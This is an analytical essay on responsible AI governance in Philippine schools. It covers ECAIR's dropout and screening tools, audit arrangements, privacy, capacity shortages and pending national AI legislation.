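The checks would also become harder after launch. Suppose that visits keep half of the 56 correctly flagged urban pupils in school. Only 42 urban pupils now drop out, 28 with a flag and 14 without one. The model appears to find 67% of dropouts instead of 80%, although it has not changed. The 28 pupils whom the visits kept in school look like false alarms. Developers who retrained the model on these records could train it not to flag the pupils who benefit from a visit. To avoid this, they would have to record who received help and account for it, an ethical duty that continues after deployment.

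### Internal and external audits

An organisation that checks its own work can also excuse its own failures. In the example, the developers want their model in schools, the reviewers work alongside them, and the council may have to explain a delay to officials who have already promised a launch. A bad result can disappear without anyone lying if each tier accepts the most favourable measure from the tier below.

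The *People & Leadership* page of a website in ECAIR's name describes a Strategic Advisory Council from academia, industry and government that provides "independent expertise on AI ethics". Independent advice is useful, but advisers usually see what the organisation chooses to show them. An auditor needs the right to ask for the data and to report an unwelcome result. The same page describes the centre's method as "We ship, test, learn, and improve". That order is fine for a clerical tool, but a dropout model needs its most important tests before schools use it.

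Internal auditors have some advantages. They can examine a system while it is still easy to change, they understand the data, and they can talk to the people who made each decision. An external auditor may arrive after the launch and see much less. In the example, even an independent auditor who saw the number of flags but not the dropout records would find that the model flagged 16% of each group, and would pass it. An external auditor can also have a conflict of interest, particularly if the organisation under review chooses and pays them.

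Internal checks are probably enough for a low-risk system. A system that affects children's schooling is better checked by both an internal team that tests it throughout development and an outside body that is free to repeat the important calculations and publish its findings. Legara's essay is compatible with this arrangement but does not ask for it. She writes that systems should be open to scrutiny, but does not specify who should audit them or what should happen when an auditor and a developer disagree. The unsettled standards in her essay are a problem for external audits too, since an outside firm can choose a lenient measure as easily as an internal team can.

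### Trust, challenge and pupils' data

At the end of her essay, Legara turns to trust, which she thinks organisations earn through how they design and oversee a system. "Trust emerges from systems that earn it, not systems that explain it," she writes. She says people need documentation they can examine and "a path to challenge an outcome". If they can see how a system behaves and respond when something seems wrong, she expects confidence to build "on its own".

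That last step is too optimistic. A rural parent who learned that the dropout model misses half of the children like hers would have good reason to trust it less. Openness is still worthwhile, because misplaced trust could lead a teacher to assume that an unflagged child is doing well. People's trust should match how well a system works, which sometimes means trusting it less.

A process for challenging outcomes also needs a body with the power to change them. Professor Ebinezer Florano proposed a similar approach to a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives that is drafting AI legislation, according to UP CIDS, a research centre at the University of the Philippines. His proposals included a right to an explanation of automated decisions, several layers of redress for people whom AI systems harm, and regulation in four tiers of risk. These would let citizens demand some of what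 Legara recommends as good design.

Even a strong right of appeal would not help the 30 rural dropouts whom the model missed. Nobody tells a family that the model has failed to flag their child, so the family has no decision to appeal. Only someone who compares results across many pupils can find the problem. At a 2026 session on public services, summarised in Digital Watch's *Trustworthy AI in Public Services* (2026), Nele Roekens said that people struggle to detect and challenge algorithmic discrimination because they lack information and power, which is why equality bodies matter. A school system therefore needs both a complaints office to handle appeals and an audit to find errors that families don't know about.

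The most practical objection to this openness is that it could expose children's personal information, since dropout systems can draw on very sensitive records. UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* reports that Malaysia's national system, which covers 5 million students, uses attendance, marks, disciplinary records, disability or learning support needs, and household income, among other indicators. A leak could affect a child for years. Legara's essay does not discuss how to reconcile scrutiny with privacy, although GovInsider reported that Angara listed both privacy and visible processes among the aims of ECAIR's governance framework.

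The conflict is smaller than it appears, because different people need different information. A parent needs her own child's record and the reasons for a flag. The public can see the urban–rural gap from the totals in the table above, without names. Those totals would have to cover a large enough area, since a count of one flagged pupil in a small village school could identify her to everyone there. An external auditor would sometimes need individual records to find out why the model fails, and could examine them on the department's computers under a duty of confidentiality.

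## Responsible AI where expertise and infrastructure are scarce

Checks like these need skilled people, good records and working computers, and many school systems are short of all three. Legara described such shortages in a 2023 presentation for the Asian Development Bank, when she was still teaching at AIM. Her fellowship essay is about the related problem of introducing AI governance among institutions with widely different capacities.

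### Four shortages in AI education

Legara, in *Bridging the AI Education Gap in Developing Countries*, named four things that AI education needs and listed common shortages under each.

| Need | What it should provide | Shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Innovation, real-world insight, mentoring, links between universities and industry | Limited local AI expertise, few mentors, little hands-on industry experience |
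| Trained educators | An updated curriculum, critical thinking, hands-on learning | Too few AI trainers, limited professional development, little interdisciplinary teaching |
| Infrastructure | Practical training, advanced research, reliable connections | Inadequate technology, unreliable internet, no state-of-the-art laboratories |
| Partnerships | More resources, a relevant curriculum, industry exposure, exchanges abroad | Difficulty linking industry and universities, few international partners, poor alignment with government programmes |

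She gave no figures for these shortages and was describing developing countries in general. She also had a stake in the subject, since one slide promotes the MSDS's place in a regional ranking of master's degrees. Still, the list is plausible, and the problems probably make each other worse. A university without trained educators produces few practitioners, and those few can often earn more in industry than by teaching.

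The slides do not mention ethics, so any link between these shortages and responsible AI is an inference. The link is clearest for the shortage of practitioners, because ECAIR's three-tier model depends on reviewers who did not build the system, and an agency with two data scientists cannot easily spare one to check the other's work. Poor infrastructure can also cause bias directly. If a remote school loses its internet connection for weeks at a time, it sends in fewer records, so the model has less data on pupils who may need the most help.

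Filling all four gaps would not be enough, though. If a country trained thousands of capable practitioners who never asked whom a model might hurt, they would build harmful systems faster.

### From one institution to a country

In *The Shape of Responsible AI*, Legara asks what it would take for CAIR's approach to governance to work nationally. She concludes that a country cannot simply apply one institution's model to everyone. Rules that work in finance do not transfer easily to education, health has different standards, and two uses of AI within one sector can need different thresholds and paperwork. Institutions also differ in their capacity and incentives.

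A monitoring rule that suits a bank may not suit a school. A bank may learn within a year or so that a customer has stopped repaying a loan, so it makes sense to check its model's predictions annually. A school might not learn for several years that a screening app overlooked a child, so an annual check would find no mistakes because nobody knew about them yet.

Legara thinks a national framework, if a country adopts one, has to "meet institutions where they are". Some could adopt strong governance right away, while others would need phased support or different mechanisms. She assumes the approach works inside CAIR and offers no outside evaluation of it.

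Merl Chandana of the research organisation LIRNEasia drew a similar lesson from an index of responsible AI in 138 countries and jurisdictions, saying that governance does not necessarily translate into responsible AI. The Philippines ranked 31st with a score of 35.46 out of 100, above the average of 19.80 for Asia and Oceania, according to The Asia Foundation.

### Translating frameworks instead of copying them

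Before her fellowship project began, Legara had read several frameworks, including the EU AI Act, which is binding law; Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which are both voluntary; Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard; and Japan's AI Promotion Act. She found that their goals overlapped, but organisations often copied one and then discovered it clashed with how they worked. One person she met joked that "TLDR" should stand for "template, learn, decontextualize, recontextualize".

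CAIR had the same problem. Its team studied many models before writing its own framework and found that "none fit us neatly". Legara attributes this to the centre's size, the kinds of high-risk systems it builds, and how quickly its teams revise them. Staff also had to be able to use the framework every day. A large company can assign documentation to a compliance department, but in a small research centre the same few people may have to write both the code and the documents.

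She does not list what CAIR changed, so it is hard to tell whether it adapted the requirements or weakened them. A requirement can fit badly because it assumes a foreign institution or because it is inconvenient. If a team replaces a 50-page report with two pages that contain the same error rates, pupils lose nothing. But if the team stops calculating error rates for each language group because nobody has time, pupils lose the protection the report was meant to provide. Anyone who drops a requirement should be able to explain what it protected and what now provides that protection.

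Local frameworks also make it harder to compare institutions. Oliver Reyes of the UP Law Center defended the responsible AI index because it tries to set common norms, saying that "otherwise we're just all going to figure this out on our own". Legara's approach can be compatible with common norms if institutions adapt their procedures but report some of the same results.

### Small steps that people enforce

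Legara also argues that small improvements often outlast grand plans. She writes that when staff see rules that nobody enforces, they learn that the whole effort is optional. A framework that demands too much has the same effect because people stop trying to follow it. She heard on her fellowship that some US states had made progress with modest measures while others had stalled after announcing ambitious frameworks. She does not name the states, so readers cannot check the comparison.

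The argument is strongest where staff time is the main constraint. If an officer has 200 hours a year to check 20 AI tools and a full review takes 40 hours, she can review five and must sign off on the other 15 without reviewing them. A ten-hour check of each tool's error rates would cover all 20.

But treating all 20 tools equally may not be the best use of her time. If three of them affect children directly, she could give each of those a full review and still have nearly five hours for each of the other 17. Starting small therefore still requires deciding which tools to review first, and Legara's essay does not offer a rule for that.

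### ECAIR's projects in practice

Project PAARAL studies the government vouchers that help senior high school students attend private schools. ECAIR researchers used open data on school locations and roads to build a network of schools, then looked for isolated areas and places where vouchers fall short of tuition. According to PIDS, ECAIR data scientist Sebastian Felipe Bundoc told a forum in June 2025 that students needed an average of 20,000 pesos of their own on top of a 9,000-peso subsidy. If both figures describe the same students, the voucher covers less than a third of the cost.

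This result is useful, and ECAIR deserves credit for publishing it because it reflects poorly on the department's own programme. The work is also a fairly safe use of AI, because the researchers analysed schools and roads and did not score individual children.

Project LIGTAS combines satellite data with records from the education department and the weather agency to estimate each school's risk from floods, landslides and extreme heat. It links those risks to learning data such as reading proficiency. By September 2025, ECAIR had a prototype dashboard that it planned to give to the education department's disaster service by the end of the year, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025). ECAIR had already turned over SALIKSeek to the planning and technology offices.

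Within a single department, transfers like these test Legara's point about scaling. ECAIR has data scientists and a governance council, but the office that receives a tool may have neither. Unless someone there takes over the checks, governance could weaken just as more people start using the system.

Sabay, the screening app for Grade 2 pupils, carries more risk because it flags individual children. It uses short speech activities and takes about 14.5 minutes per pupil. Screening a class of 40 would take nearly ten hours, compared with up to 80 hours using existing tools. Newsbytes.PH reported in November 2026 that ECAIR and DepEd's Bureau of Learning Delivery had tested the app in ten schools across five regions, and that the department planned to introduce it nationwide in 2027.

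Ten schools may be enough to find out whether teachers can use the app, but probably too few to show whether it is fair. Suppose each school has 80 Grade 2 pupils and one in ten has a difficulty. That gives 80 such children, or 16 per region if the schools are spread evenly. If the app finds 12 of the 16 in one region, its true success rate there could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. DepEd would need a much larger trial to learn whether the app works equally well for children who speak different languages at home.

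### The New Delhi presentation

ECAIR presented its approach to expansion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, in a session organised by EdTech Hub on moving from pilots to whole school systems. It set out its four-part framework, which calls for clear ownership within the department, among other conditions. In DepEd (2026), the department's statement on the event, Legara said of the partnership with EdTech Hub, "We co-design systems grounded in school realities while learning from global experience." Her essay makes a similar argument about translating frameworks.

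The partnership also addresses one of the shortages in her slides, because EdTech Hub provides research and contact with experts abroad. The Philippines is one of six countries in the hub's challenge for education ministries, which the British government supports. Outside researchers could help ECAIR find faults in its systems, but a partner that helps design a programme is not an independent auditor of it.

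Some claims about scale went beyond the evidence. DepEd wrote that it had designed Sabay to extend specialist support to about 48,000 public schools. Manila Bulletin's *DepEd showcases Filipino-led AI innovation at global education summit* (2026) described the app as "extending" that support to 48,000 schools, as if it had already reached them. Nine months later, DepEd reported ten test schools. Elmo Domino Jose, ECAIR's governance and delivery lead, also spoke of saving "millions of hours" of teachers' time, but the only time saving the department quantified in the statement was an estimated 60,000 hours a year for SIGLA.

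### The debate over national rules

Legara's ideas are relevant to the debate over whether the Philippines needs a binding AI law soon. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argued for faster action shortly before the May 2025 elections. In Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*, he wrote that regulatory uncertainty could drive investors away and that separate rules from individual agencies could overlap. He also warned that agencies lack technical staff, which could leave harmful practices unpunished even after Congress passes a law.

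Four representatives seeking enforceable rights filed House Bill 2827, which contains a proposed AI bill of rights, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026). Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already influences hiring, credit and public services, which is the case for acting soon. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has regional guidelines, but each government decides whether to adopt and enforce them.

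Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argues that Congress is "copying the wrong homework". He thinks the EU AI Act suits places that develop advanced AI, while the Philippines mostly uses systems from elsewhere and would be regulating an AI economy it does not have. He acknowledges the harm, citing political deepfakes and the threat to the outsourcing industry, which employed 1.57 million people in 2023, and attributes the danger to how people deploy AI.

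Ferrer's warning about copying resembles Legara's, but her centre, ECAIR, is a partial exception to his description of the economy because it designs systems in the Philippines and deploys them on Filipino children. A law that covered only imported products, or only the companies that use them, would not cover ECAIR. The EU AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, so some of it is relevant even to a country that builds very little AI.

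Legara wants enforcement, as supporters of a binding law do, but she shares Ferrer's wariness of borrowed rules. Her essay does not endorse or oppose any Philippine bill.

### Where the bills stand

By June 2026, the Philippine Congress had about 40 House bills and seven Senate bills on AI, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). A House working group was still discussing a substitute bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, on 13 July. *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026) reported the next day that the draft devotes more provisions to building AI than to restricting it. This weakens the fear that Congress will soon stifle the industry.

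UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* reports polls from a forum on the substitute bill. Of the respondents, 82% wanted a law with general principles that leaves detailed rules to agencies, and 86% wanted it to define the minimum contents of a right to an explanation. They disagreed about who should be in charge. A commission was favoured by 51%, but they split over which part of government it should belong to. The forum had only 138 participants, who had chosen to attend, so the polls do not measure public opinion. A law that sets general principles could allow for the differences between sectors that Legara describes, provided the agencies have people who can write and enforce the detailed rules.

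As of 6 August, the president and congressional leaders had prioritised 32 bills for passage, none of them a general AI law. LEDAC (2026), the council that coordinates their agenda, separately listed a "National AI Development Plan Bill" as an upcoming priority. In November, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131, which adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a council of government agencies to coordinate it (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy*, 2026). The president can direct departments such as DepEd by executive order, but new criminal penalties require a law from Congress.

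### Doubts about what schools need

Another criticism is that AI may be the wrong priority for Philippine schools. In *As AI Enters the Classroom, Where Does Government Stand?*, Piador asks whether ECAIR is a revolution or "just a technocratic band-aid". The schools have other large needs. Senator Loren Legarda's *Legarda pushes systems-based education reform to advance equity and human development* cites a shortage of about 165,000 classrooms and 32,916 teaching positions. Each employee in a local division office supports an average of 33 schools.

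ECAIR may still be worth the money despite this criticism. Its data scientists could not build the classrooms, but a tool such as TALINO may help officials decide where to build first. The criticism is more serious for Sabay, because a flag helps a child only if someone follows it up. Piador warns that schools without specialists may benefit less, and that children could be misclassified if oversight is poor.

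Suppose Sabay flags 1,200 of the 10,000 Grade 2 pupils in a school division, and each needs a two-hour assessment. If the division's specialists can spare 800 hours a year for the 2,400 hours of work, the last child waits three years, until Grade 5. Each new Grade 2 class makes the queue longer. Children would be flagged sooner but then wait for a specialist, and teachers might start treating an unconfirmed flag as a diagnosis.

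Piador also asks who is accountable once a pilot ends. Clear ownership, one of ECAIR's four conditions for expansion, is a reasonable answer in principle. For Sabay, ownership should include a budget for specialists as well as an office that maintains the software.

### The cost of going step by step

Legara's gradual approach suits a government with too few experts, but some people will have to wait for protection. If Sabay misses a Grade 2 child in 2027, later improvements to the department's audits will come too late to help that child in Grade 2. An institution that chooses its own first steps may also begin with the easiest ones, such as writing a policy, and leave complaints and compensation until last.

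Filipinos have some remedies in the meantime. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 lets people see and correct their personal data, complain to a regulator and seek damages. These rights are less useful when the data is accurate but the model works badly for a whole group. In *Regulating Risk*, Menon describes two bills that would go further. A Senate bill would create a national AI council to enforce an AI bill of rights, and a House bill would set up a bureau with power to classify high-risk systems and penalise developers. Both were still in committee when she wrote.

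A binding rule can be small, however. Congress could pass a short law under which every agency that uses AI to make decisions about people must name a responsible official, accept complaints and correct mistakes. This would fit Legara's preference for small steps that people enforce, and it would require less technical skill than a full audit. Families could also use the law while the government trains auditors.

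A high-risk system should be expanded in steps, with the size of each step depending on the results of the last. DepEd could introduce Sabay region by region, moving on only after checking how many children the app missed in each language group and whether specialists were able to see the children it flagged. If the department launches the app everywhere at once, the children it misses in the first year could be in Grade 3 before anyone finds the error.
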